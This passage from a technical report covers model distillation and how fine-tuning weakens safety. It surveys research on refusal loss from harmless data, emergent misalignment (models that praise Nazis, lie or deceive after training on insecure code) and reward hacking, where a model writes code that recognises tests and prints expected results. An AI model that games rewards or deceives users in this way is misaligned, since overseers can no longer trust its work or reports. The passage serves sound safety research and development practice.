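These ratios exclude the first 400,000 prompts, which both routes need. That stage took 38 units for the student and 85 for the teacher. Including it for both reduces the 9-fold saving to 3.4-fold and the 30-fold saving to 4.4-fold. A team that starts from a model with only pre-training should expect savings closer to these smaller figures.

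The off-policy row is also an extrapolation. Thinking Machines extended the logarithmic trend to estimate that the student would need about 2 million prompts in total to reach 70%, but didn't train it that far. If progress had stalled before then, the true saving would be larger. But with a stronger teacher, the student might have needed far fewer prompts, since DeepSeek used off-policy distillation to bring a model of the same size to 86%, though it didn't state how many prompts it used.

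The on-policy teacher was the same size as the student. Thinking Machines used Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same base model, because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-weight model. The operation counts, however, are for the larger teacher. The experiment therefore shows that distillation can reproduce another model's post-training with little compute. The Qwen team's comparison is better evidence for distilling a large model into a smaller one, since its teachers had 32 or 235 billion weights.

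Thinking Machines also compared the compute needed to find a good strategy with the compute needed to copy it. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute. The RL run is still needed to produce the teacher, so this saves no compute for a team that wants a single model, but it helps a team that wants to pass the same skill to several versions.

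On-policy distillation can also work with few prompts. In one run, a student trained on 5,120 of its own answers to a single maths problem came close to its teacher's score on AIME'24.

### Teachers that are not larger

Hugging Face's survey finds that many of 2026's leading models were distilled from teachers of the same size. Developers use RL to train separate copies of a model for maths, coding and other fields, then distil them all into one model. DeepSeek-V4 was trained this way, as was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had more than ten such teachers.

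The teacher can be the same model as the student, but with a better prompt. The coding company Cursor adds a hint to the prompt of its Composer 2.5 model, then trains the model to answer the same way without the hint. A team whose results depend on a long prompt could try this to avoid processing the prompt with every request.

Distillation can also reduce serving compute by shortening a model's answers. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles*, the teacher was a Qwen model trained with RL to solve maths problems concisely, and the student was the same model before RL. The student's average answer length fell from about 18,600 tokens to about 6,000, while its score on separate problems rose from 84.6% to 89.5%. Serving each answer would take roughly a third of the compute, with no change in the model's size.

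### The company assistant

Distillation can also restore abilities that a model loses in further training. Thinking Machines used it to repair a company assistant that had become much worse at following instructions after training on internal documents. The company had first tried to limit the loss by mixing in general chat data, made up of public prompts answered by the original model, Qwen3-8B. These answers preserved the model's behaviour better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. With at least 30% chat data, the model kept most of its ability to follow instructions, but no mix preserved all of it.

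The last stage was on-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The prompts came from the same public chat collection and were unrelated to the company.

| Model | Company knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, followed by distillation | 41% | 83% |

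The final model came within 2 points of the best score in each column. Mixing in chat data recovered 34 points of instruction following, and distillation added another 4. The rise in knowledge from 36% to 41% is odd, because the last stage contained no company documents. The model may already have learned the facts in those documents but been poor at using them in answers, or the gain may be partly chance.

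Even the final model answered fewer than half the company questions correctly, so a team that needs dependable facts should still use retrieval. The repair method is more widely useful. A team can keep the original weights, train on new material, and distil from the original whenever general behaviour gets worse. This adds a stage to every update, and the model's refusals may still not have recovered even if its instruction-following score has.

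### Finding a compatible teacher

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that a teacher with higher scores can fail to improve its student at all. Their student was a 1.5-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. One teacher was the same model after further RL. The other, which scored slightly higher, was a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had also trained on R1's answers. The student closed over 80% of the gap to the smaller teacher but learned nothing from the larger one.

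They think the larger model had nothing new to teach the student because both had learned from the same source. To check this, they used the RL-trained small model as the student instead. Distilling from the 7-billion-weight model lowered the student's score to about what it had been before RL, even though that teacher scored higher than the student. Distilling from the small model's own earlier version had almost the same effect.

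Distilling from an earlier version in the same way repaired the company assistant, and the different result is probably due to the prompts. Li and colleagues used maths problems, which covered the skill that RL had improved, while Thinking Machines used general chat prompts that didn't cover the company material. A team that repairs a model this way should keep prompts for the new task out of the distillation stage.

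The student and teacher also need to write in similar ways. Li and colleagues compared each model's 16 most likely tokens at every position. The overlap rose from 72% to 91% in a successful run but hardly changed in a failed one. A team can track the overlap in a short trial before paying for a full run.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also reports that its strongest teacher failed, and proposes checking whether a teacher's token scores separate the student's correct answers from its wrong ones. Li and colleagues' results suggest this check isn't enough, at least when it averages scores over whole answers. Given one correct and one wrong answer, their failed teacher scored the correct one higher 75% of the time, and their successful teacher did so 73% of the time.

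One remedy is to begin with off-policy distillation. Li and colleagues trained a student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation, and it ended up performing much better than a student that went straight to on-policy distillation. The first student had much more training overall, so the comparison doesn't show that this is the best use of a fixed budget. Using the prompt format from the teacher's training also helped and required no extra compute.

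### Trouble with long tasks

On-policy distillation reduces compounding errors but doesn't remove them. Li and colleagues tested six limits on the length of the student's answers and got the best results at 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. At 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, training became unstable late in the run. The instability began at the end of the answers and spread towards the start.

The teacher's scores may become unreliable as the student's text drifts away from anything the teacher would write. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens of a student's answer, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was only 2 points. Part of this decline would occur even if the scores stayed reliable, since less of the answer remains to be changed. LMSYS, however, succeeded with a student whose answers initially averaged over 18,000 tokens, though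 the teacher was closely related to the student and the answers soon became shorter.

For agents, *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) disputes the idea that the student drifts into situations the teacher can't handle. When the teacher took over at the points where the two models disagreed most, it could still finish the task. But its token scores didn't discourage the student from delaying the necessary action, because each score covers only the next token, and another harmless-looking step can seem likely. When the researchers showed the teacher an example of how to finish from that point, its scores did discourage delay.

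Several proposed fixes change where the teacher's guidance goes. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has the teacher take some turns during the student's attempts, and finds the largest gains on long tasks. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) concentrates training on the decisions where the teacher's help improves what the student does next. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) uses off-policy distillation instead, training the student only on the teacher's actions, not its reasoning, and adds a KL term to keep the student close to its original behaviour. These methods are recent, and a team with a short task doesn't need them.

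### Access to the teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. Any open-weight teacher can provide them, but a hosted model that returns only its own text can't, so a team using one is limited to off-policy distillation. In its simple form, on-policy distillation also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so the easiest choice is a teacher from the student's model family.

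The team has to run the teacher throughout training. At 16 bits per weight, a 32-billion-weight teacher takes 64 gigabytes and fits on one H100. A 235-billion-weight teacher takes 470 gigabytes and needs at least six, even if it uses only some of its weights for each token. The team no longer needs the teacher's GPUs after training, because the finished student runs without it.

### What providers' terms allow

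A vendor's terms may forbid distillation even when it is technically easy. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement bars customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, "except for a Permitted Exception". The two exceptions described in OpenAI's *Business Terms* allow customers to train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute or sell them, and to fine-tune models that OpenAI hosts.

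Under those terms, a company could use OpenAI's output to train an internal classifier like Airbnb's. A summariser like Intercom's writes text, so it wouldn't qualify as a classifier, and the company would have to find out whether it counts as a competing model.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid using its services to build a competing product, including by training competing models. According to KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), a German report, Anthropic's usage policy also prohibits training any AI model on Claude's output without permission, even if the model doesn't compete with Anthropic's.

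Vendors have begun to look for violations. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It described distillation as a legitimate and widely used method, but objected to using it to copy a competitor's model.

Ordinary customers may also be suspected of distillation. KIberblick describes an anonymous post from November 2026 about one such case. The author said Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The author also said the company trained no models, and suspected that its automated tests had prompted the accusation. The story is unconfirmed, but a product that depends on a vendor could stop working if the company lost access.

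An open-weight teacher avoids these service terms, but the team should still read its licence. A team that rents a training service is still responsible for its training data. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* make customers responsible for the datasets they upload. A team should therefore record which model wrote each training example and get written permission before using a vendor's output in any way the terms don't clearly allow.

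## How training for a narrow task can weaken alignment

Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data is enough to make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Emergent misalignment usually requires flawed answers or a flawed reward, so the main risk for a team with clean data and a narrow task is weaker refusals.

### Refusal loss from harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could make it answer harmful requests it used to decline. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) says the data included Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general instructions with example answers.

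In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed how few examples this takes. They trained all the weights of two chat models on 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, going through the examples five times in batches of 20, so the weights changed only 25 times. They also tested copies of each model that had first received extra refusal training on either 256 or about 10,000 safety examples. The table gives the harmful-response rate on a standard list of dangerous requests.

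| Model | Before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 100 Dolly examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

The extra safety training brought the starting rate down to zero but did little to keep it there.

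In these runs, training on 100 Alpaca examples was harsh enough to lower the Llama models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 14 to 16 points. A team that ran any off-task tests would have noticed. But the Qwen models lost only 3 to 5 points while their harmful-response rates rose above 60%. A model that has lost most of its refusals can therefore still pass a capability test.

Low-rank adapters did far less damage on small datasets. After LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples, the original Llama model had a harmful-response rate of 2.4% and the Qwen model 4.5%, both slightly lower than before. With 5,000 examples, the rates rose to 44.8% and 9.1%. The adapters may have learned very little from 100 examples because their learning rate was only four times the rate for full fine-tuning, while Thinking Machines found that the best ratio was about ten.

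### General instructions do more damage than narrow tasks

Alpaca and Dolly cover many kinds of requests, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a team trains a model on a single task. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared general and narrow data on eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The general data came from Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, a collection of programming instructions, and the narrow data consisted of school maths problems and medical questions. Most of the 138 training runs used a rank-16 adapter and 1,600 examples.

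Training on the general data usually weakened refusals. Each dataset was tested in 21 adapter runs across seven of the models. Alpaca raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The median rise was 22 points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. When asked how to rob a bank, a Llama model trained on Alpaca began to lay out a plan, while the same model trained on maths problems still refused.

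Training on the maths and medical data raised compliance by at least 10 points in only 3 of 48 runs. All three runs trained OLMo-2-13B on the maths problems, and its compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. This broadly agrees with Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who found that training on school maths barely changed one small model's harmful-response rate and greatly reduced another's.

Nobody has established why training on general instructions weakens alignment more than training on maths. One plausible reason is that general instructions teach the model to start helping straight away with almost any request, while maths answers follow a format that rarely suits a dangerous question. If so, a model trained to write customer replies is at greater risk than one trained to output a category label.

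Cao and colleagues also compare adapters with full fine-tuning more fairly, because they trained the adapters at a learning rate ten times higher than the one for full fine-tuning. On the three general datasets, two models complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning and 23% to 59% with adapters. Adapters therefore seem to preserve refusals better, even though they don't reliably preserve other abilities.

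When the researchers repeated a run with only the random seed changed, compliance differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so safety tests need repeating even when the training recipe stays the same.

### Conflicting gradients or general drift

One explanation for why a model refuses less after fine-tuning is that a small number of harmless examples have gradients similar to those of harmful ones. Training on these examples would change the weights in similar ways to training on harmful ones, so it might undo safety training.

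A 2024 study by He and colleagues supported this idea. According to Reddy and colleagues, He's team chose 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples, and training on them raised the harmful-response rate above 70%. Training on 100 random examples raised it to only 13%. The chosen examples included unusually many lists and maths questions.

If conflicting gradients were the main cause, a team could protect refusals by leaving out the examples that produce them. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least, selected with two published methods. The rates for random examples differ slightly from those in the earlier table.

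| Llama version | Random examples | Least conflict, He's method | Least conflict, Guan's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Avoiding conflicting examples lowered the harmful-response rate in five of the six comparisons, but never below 52%. Conflicting examples can make the damage worse, but general drift in the weights is enough to cause most of it, at least when training is this harsh. The choice of examples may matter more in gentler training, since He and colleagues' random examples did little harm.

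Subject matter is a poor way to identify risky examples. Maths questions were common among He and colleagues' most damaging examples, yet maths data was mostly safe in Cao and colleagues' tests. Content filters don't catch the risky examples either, because the examples contain nothing harmful.

### How refusals break

Guo and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but that fine-tuning disrupts the link between this distinction and the model's answer. In their account, a model learns during pre-training to represent harmful content. Safety training then links this representation to refusal, and that link depends heavily on the last few layers.

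To find where the route is fragile, they measured how strongly small changes to the weights affect the probability of a refusal. For each harmful prompt, let g be the gradient of the log probability of refusing. The sharpness of a group of weights is the average squared slope in the steepest direction v:

sharpness = max over v of the average of (g · v)², where v has length 1

After training on 100 harmless examples, the sharpness of one weight matrix in the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals, but only 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. In the original model, refusals also depended on fewer directions, with the steepest accounting for 49% of the measured sharpness, compared with 27% for science answers. A small change to the weights can therefore disturb refusals while leaving most knowledge intact.

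The researchers then looked at how the answer developed from layer to layer. In the tuned model, the signal for refusal words still grew towards the final layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. A high figure is expected here, because the model calculates its next word almost directly from the final layer. Copying earlier layers restored less, which is better evidence and suggests that much of the damage happens late.

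Refusals were also easy to restore. Starting each answer with an apology reduced one Llama model's harmful-response rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights. Training on 10 safety examples brought the rate to zero. Such a quick recovery suggests that the model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Cao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. For each original model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to separate harmful from harmless requests. When they applied the same probe to the tuned versions at the last word of the request, it separated the two groups about as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

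The change appeared at the last position before the answer begins. In models with weakened refusals, the gap there between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the other models. On requests from unfamiliar sources, the gap at the end of the request also shrank, to 84% of its original size. The experiment doesn't prove that the change before the answer causes the loss of refusals, because the probe shows what information is present but not whether the model uses it.

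Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuned models may stop refusing harmful requests because of forgetting or because of a tension between being helpful and being harmless. The later results are evidence against the simplest form of forgetting, in which the model can no longer tell which requests are harmful.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

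The rate depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

Two controls narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course, didn't become broadly misaligned either. Their flawed code was almost the same as in the original experiment, but the reason for writing it was different.

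Researchers have since produced the effect with other data, including bad medical, financial and car-maintenance advice. They still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

### A misaligned persona

During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writers and characters. One possible explanation is that training on bad answers strengthens the internal activity associated with malicious characters, which may then affect answers on every subject. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect car-maintenance advice and identified features associated with such characters in the model.

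In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for persona features in four open-weight models, using a tool that splits a model's activity into parts that people can often interpret. Misaligned training strengthened features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Adjusting a single feature could make a normal model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

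Nadaf found a related pattern in the activity of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. The model processed identical answers after a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, so any difference in its activity came from the description. These differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, including code. Removing their shared part from the model's activity throughout training on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared part to the model without training it on bad data produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

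This is strong evidence that existing structure in the model can control the effect. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the structure may represent more than a persona. All the measurements come from one model.

The evidence is weaker for the idea of a single, general "evil persona". In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested misaligned models on 822 prompts. Before the harmful training, they had used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each prompt was to the training data. The misaligned models gave more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers told normal models to act evil, distance had no consistent effect. If the misaligned models had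 simply adopted an evil persona, they should have shown a similar pattern.

The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues kept the flawed content but changed its format, for example from medical advice to computer code, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice changed models internally in similar ways, but training on insecure code changed a model differently. In the medical model, removing its own direction of change reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.3%.

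These results are compatible with the evidence for persona features if the model has several such features and the training data determines which ones grow stronger. In that case, a fix that works on a model trained on bad advice may fail on one trained on bad code, or even make the misalignment worse.

### The intent behind the data

Another explanation is that training on flawed answers makes a model more like the kind of assistant that would give them. Someone who hides security flaws in a customer's code is probably malicious in other ways, whereas someone who writes the same code for a course is not. This would explain why the original educational control, in which the user asked for insecure code for a course, did not produce broad misalignment.

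Nadaf found some support for this in the first weight update. With identical code, the version without an educational purpose pushed the model further towards misaligned answers, but the difference was only about 7% of the push both versions shared, and ordinary chat data pushed harder than either. After 375 updates, the expected pattern had disappeared from the models' answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

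The educational control is also less reassuring than it first seemed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found significant misalignment when they added wording from the training prompts to the test questions. The stated purpose had limited where the misalignment appeared without removing it.

Training a model on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can also cause emergent misalignment, even without malicious intent. Implied intent may still influence the result, but the evidence that it is the main cause is weaker than the evidence that the model's existing persona features are.

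### The training process

A third group of researchers looks for the cause in how training finds a solution. Soligo and colleagues argue that a general tendency to answer badly is easier to learn and more stable than one confined to a single subject. Training on bad medical advice can therefore make a model answer badly on other subjects too, even though becoming worse at medicine alone could also reduce the training loss.

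In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether different training schedules could lead to the narrower solution. They trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying the learning rate over time in five ways. No schedule produced a meaningfully better-aligned model at the same training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the loss fell, so learning the flawed data better generally made the model behave worse elsewhere.

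This explanation can be true alongside the others. Persona features could make the general solution easy to reach, and the data could determine which features matter. In practice, changing the training schedule is unlikely to make flawed data safe.

### The EMERGE benchmark

Studies of emergent misalignment have used different models, data and tests, which makes their results hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called EMERGE to allow such comparisons. The researchers trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 flawed datasets, then tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with dangerous activities. The test has 3,202 items, and the researchers left out any on the same subject as the training data.

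The score for each behaviour is the change in its rate, as a share of the largest rise possible:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives users in 20% of tests before training and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. The last column is the change in capability, in percentage points.

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Capability |
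|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

Results varied widely between base models, with no clear relationship to model size. Some of Ministral's high score may reflect lost capability, since a less able model also makes more factual errors. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because its unusual design meant that the adapters reached the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers. Full fine-tuning might affect it more.

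For a team with clean data, the most useful result is that training on a narrow subject didn't cause broad misalignment by itself. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also trained each model on a control set with the same prompts and good answers. The control for the other dataset, insecure code, was looser because it used secure code with mostly different prompts. Across all 104 control runs, the average shift was −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the flawed data.

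Ministral-3-14B was the one clear exception, with a shift of 0.275 after training on secure code. No other control exceeded 0.090. Because the prompts didn't match, the result could come from training on code in general. It could also be partly chance, since each combination of model and data had only one training run.

EMERGE also shows that models with the same misalignment rate can differ in how their behaviour has shifted. It tested the same tuned models on Betley and colleagues' eight questions and compared pairs with identical rates. In 68% of those pairs, the shift in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The insecure-code models had an average rate of zero on the eight questions, yet their discrimination score had shifted by 0.18, which a team relying on those questions would have missed. The scores come from automatic judges, which make errors.

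### Misalignment from gamed rewards

In RL, a flawed reward can have the same effect as training on flawed answers. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests might write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected results without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking, and a model that learns to do it can also learn other bad behaviour.

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward hacking in a production RL system at Anthropic led to misalignment well beyond the original tasks. Dubiński and colleagues note that some of this misalignment remained after later training on human preferences, but only in certain contexts. Taylor and colleagues found that misalignment also spread after they fine-tuned models on examples of gaming harmless tasks, so the training tasks don't need to be dangerous for this to happen.

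RL has a good record of limiting forgetting, but that does not stop a model from learning to game its reward. In the experiments where RL preserved safety scores, the rewards measured what the researchers wanted. A grader that compares a number with the correct answer is hard to game. Software tests are much easier to game, as is a language model that scores how helpful a reply seems.

### A narrow task with clean data

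Refusal loss is a direct concern for such a team because it can happen even when the training data contains no mistakes. The risk is highest with full fine-tuning on varied instructions and open-ended answers. It is lower with an adapter and a narrow question format, but OLMo's result on maths shows that it isn't zero. Refusal loss also matters less for a product like Airbnb's classifier, which returns only a probability, than for a support assistant that writes whole replies.

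The controls in EMERGE suggest that emergent misalignment is unlikely if the answers in the training data are good, but it is difficult to know that they are. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most down-voted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most up-voted ones caused some. Customer-service logs may contain bad advice, a company's code may contain security flaws, and a teacher model may pass on its mistakes in distillation.

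A small share of flawed data can also cause misalignment that ordinary tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and good chat data. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When the researchers told it to put its answer inside a Python template like those in the training data, the rate rose to 22.3%. Some misalignment remained even with 5% insecure code.

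They saw the same pattern when they tuned a model on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model responded normally to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A team should therefore include its product's own prompts, formats and subjects in its safety tests, since any flaws in the training data are most likely to show up there.

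## What distilled models keep and lose of their safety

A student model can be less cautious than its teacher. Distillation on harmless data can weaken the student's refusals, much as ordinary fine-tuning does, and the student can pick up tendencies from its teacher that nobody could spot in the training text. But distillation can also make a student safer, given a suitable teacher and prompts.

### Harmless data and the chat format

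Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three chat models of 7 to 9 billion weights into smaller models from the same families. Teachers and students had all been through safety training already. The students were trained on Dolly, the collection of harmless instructions that badly damaged safety in ordinary fine-tuning. Each student learned partly from Dolly's example answers and partly from its teacher's token probabilities.

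The researchers trained two versions of each student, one on plain text and one on the same examples in chat format, which puts special markers around each message to show who is speaking. The table gives harmful-response rates on two lists of dangerous requests, with all the models tested in chat format. The usefulness score measures how much a model's answers to ordinary instructions overlap with reference answers.

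| Student | Training | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | None | 26.7% | 12.2% | 19.8 |
| Llama 3B | Plain text | 27.4% | 29.8% | 24.8 |
| Llama 3B | Chat format | 30.9% | 39.8% | 29.0 |
| Gemma 2B | None | 16.0% | 11.6% | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2B | Plain text | 19.2% | 14.3% | 23.6 |
| Gemma 2B | Chat format | 51.4% | 19.6% | 30.2 |
| Qwen 3B | None | 36.3% | 17.7% | 22.5 |
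| Qwen 3B | Plain text | 34.9% | 17.8% | 24.0 |
| Qwen 3B | Chat format | 41.0% | 30.8% | 29.0 |

Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose by 35 points with the chat format and by 3 without it. The chat format also brought larger gains in usefulness, so a team that avoids it loses some of the benefit of distillation. Plain text doesn't reliably preserve safety either, since Llama's rate on HarmBench more than doubled with it.

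Training students on plain text protects their safety less when they are tested without chat markers. In that format, they complied with SORRY-Bench requests 13 to 21 percentage points more often than the original models did. Plain-text training seems to shift part of the safety loss to a format that testers rarely try. This matters most if users can send raw text to the model.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that safety training links refusals to the chat markers, and that training on thousands of helpful answers after the same markers weakens this link. They mainly blame the student's format, but their figures suggest that the combination of the teacher's and student's formats matters. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 51% when both used the chat format, and between 17% and 19% when only one or neither did. A student whose format differs from its teacher's may also learn less of the task,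 so using different formats isn't yet a proven fix.

Mixing the formats could be a reasonable compromise for some models. With half the examples in each format, Llama kept nearly all its gain in usefulness, and its HarmBench rate was 23%, lower than with either format alone. Gemma also kept its usefulness, but its SORRY-Bench rate was still 39%.

### Copying a teacher's refusals

One remedy is to include harmful requests in the training data and let the teacher demonstrate refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, using about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They trained three smaller models on the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini, using SFT with a LoRA. On a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts, o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to only 3.1%.

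| Student | Unsafe answers: before | All refusals | Simple refusals only | School maths: before | All refusals | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

Learning from all the refusals made Gemma and Qwen less safe. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of an adapter gave a similar result, with 19.8% unsafe answers. Llama's small rise in unsafe answers could be chance, but in repeated runs it gave fewer safe answers and more that were incoherent or irrelevant. All three models also got worse at school maths.

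The researchers suspected that o1-mini's more elaborate answers were making the students less safe. A separate model classed a third of them as borderline, meaning safe but about a sensitive subject, such as controversial history or a risky role-play. With these borderline answers removed from the training data, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were before training, and Gemma lost less safety. A student may copy the teacher's willingness to discuss a dangerous subject without learning where to stop, whereas a one-line refusal is easier to copy correctly. However, removing the answers also reduced the amount of training. Separating the two effects would require a run that removed the same number of answers at random.

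Removing the borderline answers barely improved the maths scores. The drop in those scores looks like ordinary forgetting, which is unsurprising when every training prompt is a harmful request.

Teaching the reasoning behind a refusal doesn't fully solve the problem. In *deliberative alignment*, a teacher reads a written safety policy and reasons about each request, and the student learns the reasoning and the answer without seeing the policy. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested seven teachers with six students. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers but didn't consistently produce safer students. A teacher that is too small can also make the student less capable. Reasoning from a 1.5-billion-weight model cut the general scores of a 14-billion-weight student by about half.

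The students' remaining unsafe answers tended to resemble those of the model they had started from. Many prompts that drew an unsafe answer also drew safe ones in most of eight attempts. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore had the student answer each prompt eight times and kept the answer whose internal activity was least like the original model's. This cut harmful-response rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests, but lowered maths scores by about 8% and general-knowledge scores by 11%. The method also requires eight answers for every request, which could cancel the saving from using a small model.

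### When a model teaches itself

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with something added to its prompt, such as the hints Cursor uses. If the teacher's weights change along with the student's, small changes can build up. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found that this can destroy a model's refusals even when all its first answers are safe.

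They trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen and Phi models on 20 harmful requests that both models handled safely. The teacher's prompt contained a harmless cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and the student, which didn't see the cue, learned to answer as the teacher did. With "Excellent" as the cue and answers written by the teacher, compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 26% to 94% for Phi and from 31% to 97% for Qwen. With answers written by the student, it reached between 47% and 57%. Scores for school maths and following instructions didn't fall.

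Two controls point to the changing teacher as the cause:

- **SFT on the first safe answers.** Compliance fell slightly.
- **Distillation from a frozen teacher.** The teacher kept its original weights, and compliance didn't rise.

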